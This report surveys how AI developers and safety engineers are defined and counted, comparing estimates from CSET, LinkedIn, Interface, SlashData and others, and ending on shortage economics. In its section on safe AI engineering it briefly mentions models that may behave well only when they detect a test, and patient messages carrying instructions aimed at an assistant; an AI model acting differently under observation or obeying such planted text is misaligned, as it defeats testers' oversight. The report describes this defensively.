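# The Supply of AI Developers and the Training of Engineers for Safe AI

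## What do "AI developer", "safe AI engineering" and "shortage" mean?

The supply of AI developers is the number of people who can build artificial intelligence systems and are willing to do so for the pay on offer. Governments write plans to enlarge it, companies bid against one another for it, and analysts treat its size as a measure of what a country can do in AI. A much smaller number of people study the dangers of AI for a living. Both groups matter to safety because somebody has to test the systems, read the logs and fix what breaks.

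Arguments about the supply of AI developers or safe AI engineers often stall because people use the same terms differently. "AI developer" can mean anyone whose CV mentions machine learning, or only someone who trains models. "Shortage" may refer to unfilled jobs or to jobs that ought to exist but don't. The choice of definition can affect an estimate more than anything else. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) applied a narrower definition than their research centre had used before, and the estimate of the American AI workforce fell by about 98%.

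### Who counts as an AI developer

That centre is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It divides what people loosely call the AI workforce into three labour markets: people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI changes. For example, a hospital might introduce an AI scheduling assistant that moves appointments in response to requests in plain English. The programmer who builds the assistant belongs to the first market, the ward manager who uses it to fill next week's clinics belongs to the second, and the telephone receptionist who never uses it but now takes half as many calls belongs to the third.

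CSET argues that nobody can diagnose a lack of technical staff from totals that mix the three. A country could teach a million people to use chatbots at work and be no better able to build one. Similarly, a sudden rise in job adverts that mention AI tools can look like demand for engineers when the employers want accountants who can use a chatbot.

An AI developer is someone whose job contributes directly to the technical work of building AI systems, rather than using them. "System" covers both the model, which learns patterns from data, and the software around it that turns the model into something a hospital can use. Borderline roles require some judgement. Under CSET's test, a project manager on a technical AI team counts, but an administrator who looks after a company's cloud databases does not, because that work would be needed with or without AI. CSET's wording also requires AI-specific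 skill, but the grid that Rathinam and Kinoshita gave their human labellers includes any role that clearly contributes to building AI systems, even one that needs no such skill.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes much of the comparative data on jobs, defines the AI workforce as "workers possessing the skills necessary to develop and maintain AI systems". That definition includes a machine-learning PhD who now runs a bank's marketing department, whereas CSET's excludes her. *Technical Tiers* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2025) instead sorts people by depth of technique into three groups: those with no technical role in AI, those who write software or analyse data with basic methods, and specialists in deep learning, the family of techniques behind today's language models. This helps governments find out where their specialists are, but it is unclear where a programmer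 who builds products on top of a model but has never trained one belongs, because the scheme lists software developers in its middle tier and people who "apply" generative models in its top one. A definition based on jobs is better for finding out who is building AI now, while one based on skills is more useful for estimating how many others could join them.

### What the builders do all day

Suppose the same hospital also wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. A data engineer writes the software that pulls records from the booking system, the text-message service and the clinics' spreadsheets, removes duplicates and delivers one clean table every night. *Data engineer*, an occupational standard from Skills England, the government body that oversees skills training, gives the aim of the job as making data accessible and valid so that an organisation can judge and improve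 its performance. She is an AI developer if her table feeds a model, but an ordinary data worker if it only feeds a quarterly report.

A machine-learning engineer makes the model work inside a running product. She might spend a day finding out why last night's predictions arrived late, or why they have got worse since the hospital opened a second clinic. *Beyond Job Titles* (Cao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 36,081 early-career job adverts from LinkedIn and found that this work on running systems distinguishes machine-learning engineers from data scientists. Employers wanted data scientists to develop models that answer a question or predict an outcome, while they wanted machine-learning engineers to connect models to software, build the processes that prepare the data and check how the models behave in use. Nearly all the adverts were for internships, so the contrast describes what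 companies ask of beginners.

The application developer connects a product to a finished model instead of training one. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to these models over the internet. She writes the standing instructions that tell the model what its job is (the "prompt"), decides which hospital records it may read and which actions it may take, tests it on real requests, and rewrites the instructions when it makes mistakes. Most agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, seem to be built this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial, and 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model rather than retraining one. The data come from 2025 and partly from the researchers' own professional networks, so the exact share deserves little weight.

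People who do this work often don't have the title of developer. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who fit existing models into products. Only four were software engineers; four were designers and two worked in marketing.

An AI researcher works further from practical settings such as hospitals. Researchers propose changes to the way models learn, code them and run experiments. The changes usually do not help, and researchers write up the ones that do. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) uses public job descriptions from the large AI companies to distinguish research scientists from research engineers. Research scientists typically hold a doctorate and are responsible for new ideas, while research engineers make sure that a new design will train across dozens of processors without crashing. The distinction is becoming less clear. Anthropic gives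 all its technical staff the same title, and one research scientist newly hired at Meta described a job much like that of a mid-level software engineer. Piskala acknowledges that public job descriptions can be aspirational. Still, titles can be misleading outside the famous companies too. Pal and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who spends 80% of her time on machine learning while a colleague with the same title does only conventional programming.

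### Safe AI engineering and AI safety work

Safe AI engineering means building, testing and running AI systems so that the people responsible foresee how the systems can fail, keep failures rare, notice the ones that happen and limit the damage. Every team that ships an AI product needs it.

The engineer who tests the hospital's scheduling assistant before release begins by listing what could go wrong: two patients with the same name, a request to "move Thursday's list" in a week with a public holiday, a message from a patient that contains instructions meant for the assistant. She runs hundreds of such requests on a copy of the booking system, where mistakes harm nobody, and counts the wrong bookings. Based on the count, she changes the prompt or removes a permission that the assistant never needed. Before release, she adds a log of every change the assistant makes and a rule that a person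 must confirm any change to an operation. She also checks that the clerks can switch the assistant off and book by hand.

These practices are ordinary. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build agents on large language models, describes much the same ones: trials in a sealed-off environment, tests of the model's connections to other software, points at which a human must approve, and conditions that make the agent stop. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% depended mainly on human checking to judge quality. The builders named reliability as their hardest problem. Several teams told interviewers that they released agents to their own staff first, where errors do less harm and a colleague can catch them.

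Employers write such duties into ordinary job descriptions. Under a proposed standard from Skills England, machine-learning engineers are responsible for documenting risks and possible remedies and complying with policies on security, ethics and data. Jobsgopublic, a British job board, carried an advert for an AI engineer at No 10, the prime minister's office, who would both build the team's AI systems and set the standard for how they are "evaluated, bounded, and documented".

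AI safety work is a specialism whose main purpose is to reduce serious risks from AI, either through technical research or through policy, governance and advocacy. For example, a safety researcher might study whether models deceive their testers. She designs an evaluation (a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves) in which a model would score better by hiding something. She runs it many times, varies the clues that might let the model detect that it is being tested, and compares the results. Her work produces a finding and perhaps a method that others can reuse, but not a product.

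That finding matters to the hospital's engineer. If some models behave well only when they can tell a test from real use, her hundreds of trial bookings make the assistant look safer than it is, and she has neither the time nor probably the training to discover this herself. Deception researchers also depend on engineers like her, since a method for catching deception protects no patient until an engineer uses it. But the two groups have to be counted separately, because even a thousand more people in one would not fill a shortage in the other.

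The categories partly overlap. An engineer at a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models, who works full-time on a monitor that detects dangerous behaviour is both an AI developer and an AI safety worker. A lawyer who drafts rules for such companies is an AI safety worker but not an AI developer. In doubtful cases, a job counts as safety work if its main purpose is to reduce serious risk from AI, and as engineering if its main purpose is to build a product that works properly.

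### Shortage and need

Economists use "shortage" more strictly than employers do. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines it as a sustained state in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions in a particular place and time. Under this definition, a post that stays open for six weeks is not evidence of a shortage, because a healthy market always has some vacancies. A firm that offers half the going rate and gets no applicants is not facing a shortage either.

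Need, by contrast, is the number of workers a task requires, whether or not anyone is offering to pay them. It cannot be read from market data, so someone has to decide what counts as doing the task properly and then work out how many people that would take. Every estimate of need can therefore be disputed on grounds that do not apply to a count of vacancies.

Need and demand can differ widely, as they do in health care, where planners have measured both. *Forecasting imbalances in the global health labor market and devising policy responses* (Scheffler, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) compared need, demand and supply across 165 countries. It based need on a World Health Organization benchmark of 4.45 doctors, nurses and midwives per thousand people, the density associated with a middling score on an index of twelve health indicators. An advisory committee chose that score, and a higher one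 would have produced a larger estimate of need from the same data. In 2013 the low-income countries needed about 4.9 million health workers, had about 693,000, and could pay for about 638,000. They therefore had about 55,000 more workers than they could pay for, but 4.2 million fewer than they needed.

Sierra Leone has such a surplus. Pieterse and Saracini (2025), in *Employed but Unpaid, Volunteers or Paradoxical Surplus?*, collected staffing figures from ten of the country's sixteen districts and found 2,672 clinical staff in local health units working off the payroll, compared with 2,613 on it. Two of the women they interviewed had waited eight years for a salary. The country has very high maternal mortality, yet it has trained health workers whom it does not pay. Most of the unpaid staff had trained only as auxiliaries, so putting them all on the payroll would still leave the country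 short of nurses and midwives. This distinction matters for any field that measures its workforce by headcount.

Demand can also exceed need, so employers can be short of people for work beyond what planners think necessary. In upper-middle-income countries in 2013, demand for health workers exceeded supply by 5.3 million, while need exceeded supply by only 3.7 million.

The hospital's managers have budgeted for one engineer to test the scheduling assistant and have hired her, so there is no vacancy and no shortage. But if a careful release would take three engineers, the hospital has only a third of the people it needs, and statistics on job openings won't count the other two. Barnow and colleagues mention an old term for something close to this, the "social demand shortage" of the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, in which the labour market clears but produces fewer workers than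 society would like. Barnow and colleagues are thinking mainly of occupations where government holds pay down. In AI safety, the same result may have a different cause, since an employer weighs the cost of testing against its own losses, and part of the harm from a bad release falls on people who had no say in the budget.

Writers on the workforce often mix these ideas up, even in health care, where the distinction is decades old. *A synthesis of recent analyses of human resources for health requirements* (2016) covers planning documents from rich countries. Some of these documents use "shortage" for vacant posts, and others use it for any excess of requirements over supply. People who say that AI safety is short of talent may likewise mean either that organisations with money cannot fill their posts, or that far more people ought to be doing the work than anyone now pays for. Higher salaries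 might solve the first problem, while the second calls for new posts.

### Stock, flow and full-time equivalents

A stock is the number of people in a field at one moment, and a flow is the number who enter or leave it over a period. Rathinam and Kinoshita's estimate of about 519,000 AI developers in the United States in March 2026 is a stock. Their count of 331,445 job adverts for 2025 is a flow of adverts, not people. A post that changes hands twice in a year can produce two adverts, and some adverts lead to no hire, so the count does not measure how many people joined the field. The number of graduates a training programme reports each year is also a flow. A hundred graduates add a hundred people to the stock only if all of them find posts and nobody already in the field leaves.

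A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, so two half-time workers count as one FTE. Five professors who each give one day a week to AI safety are five people by headcount but one FTE. The difference between headcount and FTE hardly matters in a count of half a million developers, but it can change the answer for a small specialism with many part-timers, students and academics.

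AI developers and safety specialists should therefore be discussed separately, and so should shortage and need. One question is whether there are enough people to build the AI systems that employers want. Another is whether enough people, both in ordinary engineering teams and among safety specialists, can make those systems safe.

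## How many AI developers are there in the world?

Nobody knows exactly, because official labour-force surveys sort people by occupation, and Pal and colleagues point out that the standard occupations are too coarse to separate AI developers from other technical workers. Researchers instead use job adverts, online profiles, publications and their own surveys. Their recent estimates range from about half a million for the United States alone to between seven and nine million worldwide, and most of the difference comes from how they define an AI developer.

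### The early estimates

In October 2017 *The New York Times* reported that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for "serious artificial intelligence research". The article, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Tech Giants Are Paying Huge Salaries For Scarce AI Talent*, attributed the number to Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built AI products for other companies.

The figure of 10,000 spread quickly, and its meaning changed. By December, a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide* gave it as the number of people able "to spearhead serious new AI projects". *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members* (Roca, 2019) reports that the European Commission's in-house think tank used it in a March 2018 strategy note as the number of AI experts in the world.

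Element AI had already replaced the figure a month before the Commission's note. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a Bloomberg article of 7 February, reports the company's explanation that it had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. The original figure was a rough count of conference-goers that people had treated as the world's supply of AI experts.

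For its new estimate, the company searched LinkedIn for people who had earned a PhD since 2015, mentioned a technical term such as "deep learning" or "computer vision", and listed coding skills such as Python. It found about 22,000, of whom about 3,000 were looking for work. Without the 2015 cut-off, the total was at most 90,000. Both figures exclude people without a doctorate, including engineers with a master's degree and ten years' experience training models.

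Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had put the world total at 200,000 to 300,000 in December 2017. Its figure included practitioners in industry as well as researchers, which probably explains most of the gap, but the study gave little detail on its method. A year later, Axios' *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet* (2018) reported that Diffbot, a start-up whose software extracts facts from web pages, had counted more than 720,000 people with AI skills. Diffbot had looked only for expertise in machine learning, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. Its count was more than twice Tencent's, even though machine learning is a narrower field than AI as a whole.

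Element AI's 2019 report, which VentureBeat covered, added a count of conference authors. In 2018, 22,400 people published at least one paper at 21 leading conferences, 19% more than the year before. That number is close to the 22,000 LinkedIn profiles in the previous report only by coincidence. The LinkedIn count itself rose to more than 36,000 in a single year. Training a specialist takes longer than a year, so many of the 14,000 newcomers had probably just reworded their profiles.

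Element AI also had a commercial interest in scarcity, because customers who believed they could never hire their own AI team were more likely to buy from it. The Bloomberg article called the incentive obvious. Jean-François Gagné, the co-founder and chief executive, replied that he wanted governments and universities to put more effort into training, and that the shortage was real enough to slow Element AI's own growth. His reply does not remove the conflict of interest, but a company that cared only about making talent look rare would probably not have raised its own upper limit from 10,000 to 90,000 within months and explained how it reached the new figure.

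*US AI Workforce*, an earlier paper from Georgetown's CSET, lists the figures from Tencent, Element AI and Diffbot and attributes the gaps between them to different definitions and measurement methods.

### CSET's count for the United States

Rathinam and Kinoshita began with job adverts from Lightcast, a company that collects adverts and online work profiles. They drew 56,000 American adverts, some at random from the full set and others from those that mention AI or machine learning, so that the sample would include enough AI jobs and enough jobs easily mistaken for them. Experts then read 1,023 adverts and marked 230 as AI development. They judged each job mainly by its title and duties, since a list of skills often names tools that the person hired will use but not build.

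Reading adverts by hand is slow, so the researchers wrote more than 60 rough rules to label the rest. Some rules check for words, such as the phrase "build machine learning pipelines", which counts in a job's favour, or the title "attorney", which counts against it. Others use answers from a small language model, which can distinguish a business analyst who helps a team develop an AI product from one who builds dashboards. Every rule makes mistakes, so a statistical program compared where the rules agreed and disagreed and gave each advert a provisional label. The researchers used 50,000 of these labelled adverts to train a logistic regression, a simple model that gives a yes or a no based on an advert's text.

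The classifier was tested on another 108 adverts, 45 of which human readers had marked as AI development. It found 43 of the 45, a recall (the share of real cases it catches) of 95.6%. It also wrongly flagged seven adverts for other jobs, so 43 of the 50 adverts it flagged were correct, a precision of 86%. The brief's results table lists 63 AI adverts and 45 others, but the percentages fit only if those two counts are swapped, as the brief's text implies.

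The test was easier than the real task in one respect, because AI development made up 42% of the test adverts but only about 0.8% of all American adverts in 2025. When real cases are so rare, even a tiny error rate can produce many false ones. The classifier found 331,445 AI adverts in 2025, which implies a total of about 41 million adverts. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary advert in a thousand, about 41,000 of the AI adverts it found, or roughly one in eight, would be false. The error rate on ordinary adverts must be low, since the classifier flagged only 0.3% of the 484.6 million adverts published between January 2010 and February 2026, but a test on 108 adverts is too small to establish how low.

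That 0.3% amounts to 1.6 million adverts for AI development. Their share of all adverts dipped in 2023, along with demand for technical staff generally, and has risen since 2024 but stayed below 1%. Nearly 45% of the AI development adverts were for data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers. Even among adverts for machine-learning engineers, only 94% were for AI development, and one of the exceptions involved writing mapping software for sensor data.

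To get from adverts to people, Rathinam and Kinoshita took each occupation in turn, multiplied the number of people employed in it by the share of its adverts that were for AI development, and added up the results:

AI developers = sum over all occupations of (people employed × share of adverts for AI development)

For example, 52% of the adverts for data scientists were for AI development, as were 94% of those for machine-learning engineers. If the United States employed 100,000 data scientists, the method would count 52,000 of them as AI developers. Adding up the counts for all occupations gave about 519,000 AI developers in March 2026, or 0.3% of the American workforce.

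CSET's older method was to count everyone in a list of occupations, whatever work they actually did. It gives an AI workforce of nearly 28 million people in the United States, or about one in six American workers, and 80 million job adverts for the same period.

### Do current staff resemble the adverts?

Estimating the number of AI developers from job adverts requires assuming that if 52% of the adverts for data scientists are for AI development, then 52% of working data scientists do it. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs, although studies of other skills also rely on it.

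Job adverts show which workers employers want to hire, and in a growing field these differ from the workers they already have. Suppose a retailer employs 90 data scientists to analyse sales and advertises for ten more to build AI. All of its adverts are for AI development, so once the ten had started work, the method would count all 100 data scientists as AI developers, when only ten would be. Frequent job changes have a similar effect, because a post that someone leaves every year produces more adverts than one that someone keeps for a decade.

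Counts based on job adverts can also be too low, because existing staff can move into AI work without any advert. CBRE (2026), a property company that tracks technology workers because they fill offices, reports that San Francisco and New York each gained more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, partly because employers converted existing jobs into AI jobs.

The estimate also depends on the years covered. The 52% for data scientists is based on adverts since 2010, and Rathinam and Kinoshita do not state whether all the shares behind the 519,000 cover the same period. If they do, adverts from years when few employers built AI make the estimate too low for 2026. If AI development instead made up 0.8% of employment, its share of adverts in 2025, the United States would have well over a million AI developers. That is probably too many, because a growing field has a larger share of adverts than of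 employment. A range of half a million to a million seems a fairer reading of CSET's evidence than the exact figure.

The estimate is also less reliable for managers. Vice-presidents of engineering and data managers make up a large part of the estimated workforce but not of the job adverts. CSET leaves open whether this difference reflects a real gap between the staff companies have and the staff they want. The method could also produce it, since companies fill many senior posts by promotion and the few they advertise may not be typical.

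### Counts of the wider world

No one has applied CSET's method to the whole world. Most international counts start from online profiles, and the largest comes from LinkedIn. *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI website, puts "AI engineering talent" at 7 in every 1,000 LinkedIn members in 2024, up 130% since 2016. With a billion members, that is about 7 million people. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026) reports more than 1.3 billion members by January 2026, so the same share would now be about 9 million.

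LinkedIn uses a broad rule that counts any member who lists at least two AI engineering skills or has ever held an AI job. Those skills include "AI Strategy" and "AI Productivity", so a management consultant who lists both counts. The rule also counts a machine-learning engineer who left the field five years ago.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), from Interface, the European think tank that published *Technical Tiers*, gives a much smaller number of about 1.6 million AI professionals across 84 countries. It identified them among 616 million people in September 2025, using data from Revelio Labs, a company that gathers public work profiles. A language model then sorted these professionals into the three tiers that Pal and colleagues had devised.

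Interface describes the 1.6 million as technical professionals, but the lowest tier consists of people who work in non-technical roles or are merely interested in AI. In Germany, for example, the lowest tier has nearly 25,000 people, the middle tier has more than 75,000 software and data professionals, and the top tier has more than 17,000 deep-learning specialists. Only about 15% of the German total work directly with deep learning. The share is probably smaller in most countries, since Germany ranked fifth of 31 countries for its proportion of specialists in the earlier study by Pal and colleagues, while India ranked last. If Germany's share is near the top of the range, the whole dataset contains at most about 230,000 deep-learning specialists.

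The 1.6 million figure also doesn't show whether the workforce is growing. Pal and colleagues reported the same total from 2024 data, but their count covered 31 countries and used a different set of profiles.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, uses data from Zeki, which looks for authors and inventors of AI research, datasets and models. Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The 21 countries in the report's chart add up to about 523,000. That total is close to CSET's 519,000, but the people are largely different. CSET's figure covers one country and consists mostly of ordinary engineers, including those who keep a bank's fraud model running and never publish anything. Zeki's data leaves such engineers out, and 42% of the Americans in it hold a PhD.

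CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) uses LinkedIn data to put the number of technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in mid-2026, up 45% from a year earlier. Training cannot account for growth that fast, and CBRE's remark about converted jobs suggests that much of it came from people already in the industry.

Surveys of programmers produce even larger numbers. *Progression of how developers engage with AI* (2026), by the research firm SlashData, reports that 9% of professional developers build and train AI models, 26% develop models or infrastructure for AI, and 32% add AI functions to applications. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* cites SlashData's estimate of 36.5 million professional developers at the beginning of 2025. Applying the percentages to that estimate gives about 3.3 million people who build and train models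 and about 11.7 million who add AI to applications.

CSET's definition of an AI developer includes engineers whose job is to build products on a finished model, so SlashData's figure of 11.7 million cannot be dismissed outright. But SlashData's survey counts any developer who does this work at all, even a web designer who spent one afternoon adding a chatbot to a shop's website, while CSET goes by the main duties of a job. The gap between the two counts will grow as AI functions become a normal part of software.

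SlashData estimates that there are 48.4 million developers of every kind. According to its *Global Developer Population* (2025), the firm combines its own surveys with employment statistics and activity on GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites that programmers use. Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption* gives only 27 million. Any estimate of AI developers calculated as a percentage of all developers therefore depends on which total is used. GitHub has more than 180 million users, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), but these are accounts, including those of students, hobbyists and people who signed up once to download a program.

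The table sets these counts side by side. The totals of 523,000, 7 million and 3.3 million are calculations from the published figures.

| Who counts | Number | Source | Coverage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People whose job is to build AI systems | about 519,000 | Rathinam and Kinoshita | United States | March 2026 |
| Everyone in CSET's older list of occupations | nearly 28 million | Rathinam and Kinoshita | United States | 2026 |
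| Technology workers with AI skills | 751,000 | CBRE | United States and Canada | June 2026 |
| Authors and inventors of AI research, datasets and models | about 523,000 | Stanford HAI | 21 countries, without China | 2025 |
| AI professionals in three tiers, the lowest non-technical | about 1.6 million | Interface | 84 countries, without China | September 2025 |
| LinkedIn members with two AI engineering skills or an AI job, past or present | about 7 million | *The AI Workforce* | LinkedIn members worldwide | 2024 |
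| Professional developers who build and train AI models | about 3.3 million | SlashData | World | Share from early 2026, total from early 2025 |
| Software developers of all kinds | 48.4 million | SlashData | World | Late 2025 |
| GitHub users | more than 180 million | heise online | World | October 2025 |

### Why the numbers disagree

Differences in definition explain most of the gaps, even when researchers use the same data. CSET's count uses job adverts from Lightcast, as do the AI Index figures that Our World in Data republishes in *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). The AI Index counts an advert as an AI job if it lists at least one AI-related skill, and those skills include AI ethics and governance. A bank's advert for a compliance officer familiar with AI governance would therefore count, but the people who read adverts for CSET would have rejected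 it.

Self-reporting is a separate problem, because people write their own profiles and have good reason to mention whatever employers are looking for. Roca, who worked with LinkedIn's data at Microsoft, found that a search for terms such as "machine learning" also brings up recruiters, salespeople and public speakers. He trained a classifier to remove them, using job adverts as examples because employers describe jobs more consistently than people describe themselves. He kept only profiles that the classifier scored at 95% or higher, but he called that threshold arbitrary and declined to publish a world total because it would have depended on the threshold.

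Profiles can also miss people. The OECD normally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of its labour force, according to its note on method, *LinkedIn data*. It made an exception for India, which falls below that level, because of the country's importance. Indian totals from LinkedIn may therefore be less complete than those for other countries. Revelio Labs weights its data to correct for jobs and places with too few profiles, but Interface still expects office workers with a strong online presence to be over-represented. Interface's sorting of profiles also adds some error, since the language model agreed with human judges on 80 of 100 test profiles.

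China is the largest gap in the worldwide counts. Interface leaves out the country's domestic workforce because professional networks like those Revelio Labs draws on have few Chinese users. Zeki's data also exclude China. Official Chinese figures tend to count companies instead of developers. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites a government research institute's count of more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, or 15% of the world's total. Converting that count into a number of developers requires knowing how many the average company employs. An average of 50 would mean 330,000 developers, and an average of 200 would mean 1.3 million.

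There seems to be no public count of Chinese AI developers comparable to CSET's or Interface's. Interface mentions research that counts more than 500,000 technology workers in cities like Beijing and Shanghai, but most of them presumably do not build AI. Pal and colleagues repeat a claim that China accounts for nearly half of the world's AI experts, but they link it to a tracker of elite researchers, whose number is a poor guide to how many ordinary developers there are.

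China's AI output suggests that it has a very large number of AI developers. According to the AI Index, China produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States, and leads the world in AI publications and patent grants. Any world total that omits China is probably too low by at least several hundred thousand developers, and possibly by more than a million.

### Which figure to use

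CSET's count is the best available estimate of how many people build AI in the United States, provided that half a million is treated as a rough lower figure. Interface's tiers are more useful than its total for comparing countries, because a country with many people in the lowest tier may have few who can train a model. The AI Index data are suited to questions about research talent. The LinkedIn and CBRE figures better describe the pool from which employers might recruit, since they include people with relevant skills who now do other work. SlashData's survey measures how far AI has spread through ordinary programming.

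Any world figure under CSET's definition is a guess. The United States has 42% of the authors and inventors in the AI Index chart. If AI developers were spread the same way, 519,000 Americans would imply about 1.2 million developers outside China. But ordinary engineers are probably less concentrated in America than leading researchers are. Interface finds that India's AI workforce is only slightly smaller than America's, whereas Zeki finds fewer than a quarter as many authors and inventors there. If America had only a quarter of the developers outside China, the total outside China would be about 2.1 million, or twice that if CSET counted only half of America's developers. With China added, a total of two to five million seems reasonable. Element AI's 10,000 was far too low even for its time as a count of people who could build AI systems, and LinkedIn's 9 million is probably too high for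 today.

### Where AI developers work

AI developers cluster in a few cities. According to CBRE, the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington have 37% of the AI-skilled technology workers in the United States, with nearly 99,000 in the Bay Area and nearly 68,000 in New York. In Canada, 60% of such workers are in Toronto, Montreal or Vancouver. The largest cluster is in Bengaluru, India, where Interface counts more than 207,000 AI professionals, over twice as many as in any American city. Indian totals lean towards software and data work, though, and the United States still has more deep-learning specialists. Within the European Union, Munich has the most specialists, with just over 3,000, ahead of Berlin with 2,850.

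Many AI developers work outside technology companies. Technology firms employ 58% of Seattle's AI-skilled workers and 52% of the Bay Area's, but only 36% in Denver, which has the third-highest share. In New York and Dallas, a fifth work in financial services. In Washington, nearly a third work for professional and business services firms, a category that includes consultancies. In 2018, Diffbot also found hundreds of thousands of skilled people outside the largest technology companies.

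Few organizations train the most capable models. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that the AI Index lists for 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of them. So the typical AI developer is more likely to work for a bank, a retailer or a consultancy than to train frontier models. Developers at these firms build much smaller systems or adapt what the frontier companies sell.

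It is also becoming harder to say who counts as an AI developer. Bollmann-Dodd (2026), in *The Rise of the Builder*, announced that SlashData would begin to survey "builders", people with no background in software who use AI tools to make applications. A shop manager who builds a stock-ordering assistant this way has made an AI system, but her job title, her profile and any advert for her post would not show it.

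### How migration is changing

For decades the United States drew AI talent from around the world, but the AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

The headline describes people moving to the United States, but the mobility data in the same chapter measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. The rolling twelve-month average of America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both. The 89% figure seems likely to come from the same data, and if it does, it does not prove that arrivals have nearly stopped.

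The numbers are also small. If the averages are monthly, the peak of 324.6 is about 3,900 people a year, less than 2% of the 220,520 authors and inventors now in the country, and the 2025 figure is about 310 a year. A few years of low migration would hardly reduce the American total, but could matter a good deal to research groups that rely on foreign recruits. According to Interface, foreign workers make up 67% of the top AI researchers at American institutions.

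The United States still gains more of these people than it loses. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at 16.9 on the same scale, and Canada lost 7.1 after strong gains around 2020. The few countries with a net gain include Saudi Arabia, at 3.1, and Denmark, at 2.1.

Part of the American decline reflects a wider slowdown. BCG (2026), a consultancy that tracks highly skilled workers, found that cross-border moves by AI talent fell by 12% in 2025, about as much as moves by skilled professionals generally. But a 12% fall worldwide cannot explain an 80% fall in one country, so something specific to the United States must have changed.

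Interface also reports that between April 2024 and September 2025, more AI professionals moved from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in the period it has studied. This is compatible with the AI Index's small net gain, since the United States can lose people to Europe and still attract more from elsewhere. Interface links the change to visa rules and cuts in science funding. However, one of its examples, a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main route for foreign technical staff, came too late to explain much of the change, because the government announced it only in September 2025, the month in which the data end.

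AI professionals who move abroad increasingly come from India rather than China. Interface uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. In the United States, the share of AI professionals with a first degree from India rose from 15.6% to 19.0% between the two snapshots, while the share with one from China fell from 10.6% to 7.7%. In Singapore, the Chinese share fell from 15.3% to 10.8%, and in Ireland, the Indian share rose from 21.9% to 29.8%.

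Interface attributes the decline in the Chinese-trained share partly to developers going home, drawn by research money from Beijing and put off by suspicion abroad. But the share would also fall if the number of Chinese-trained developers stayed the same while the rest of the workforce grew. For that alone to bring the share from 10.6% down to 7.7%, the American AI workforce would have had to grow by about 38% in a year and a half. CBRE's growth figures make that more plausible than it sounds. If many Chinese-trained developers have gone home, the world counts have become less complete, because the data behind them leave out China and so no longer include these developers.

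## Is there a shortage of AI developers?

Employers seem to be short of experienced engineers in a few new specialisms, while beginners outnumber the jobs open to them. Most published claims of a shortage are much broader. They rest on job adverts, employer surveys or forecasts, none of which directly measures a shortage as economists define it.

### How a shortage arises and ends

Economists worked out how to test for such a shortage in the 1950s, when American employers complained that they could not find engineers. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether there was a shortage and in what sense one could exist. Arrow and Capron's *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959) presents the resulting model, in which demand rises faster than pay adjusts, so posts stay empty for a time.

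An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that when AI engineers earn w thousand dollars a year, employers want 1,400 − 4w of them and 200 + 2w people are willing to do the work. Each extra $1,000 of pay removes four posts and attracts two people. The market settles where the two numbers are equal:

1,400 − 4w = 200 + 2w, so w = 200

At $200,000, 600 engineers fill 600 posts. Then a new kind of AI model comes out and employers want 300 more engineers at every level of pay, so demand becomes 1,700 − 4w.

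| Pay | Posts employers want to fill | People willing to work | Empty posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| $225,000 | 800 | 650 | 150 |
| $250,000 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

Higher pay closes the gap, but it fills only 100 of the 300 extra posts. Employers drop the other 200 because the work is worth less than $250,000 to them. Those employers may still complain that they cannot find engineers, which is true at a salary of $200,000.

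The result depends heavily on how easily people can move into the work. If nobody could retrain in time, supply would stay at 600 and pay would have to reach $275,000 to close the gap. The National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) likewise says that shortages in research fields are short-lived where students and researchers can switch quickly, and last longer where switching takes a lot of retraining.

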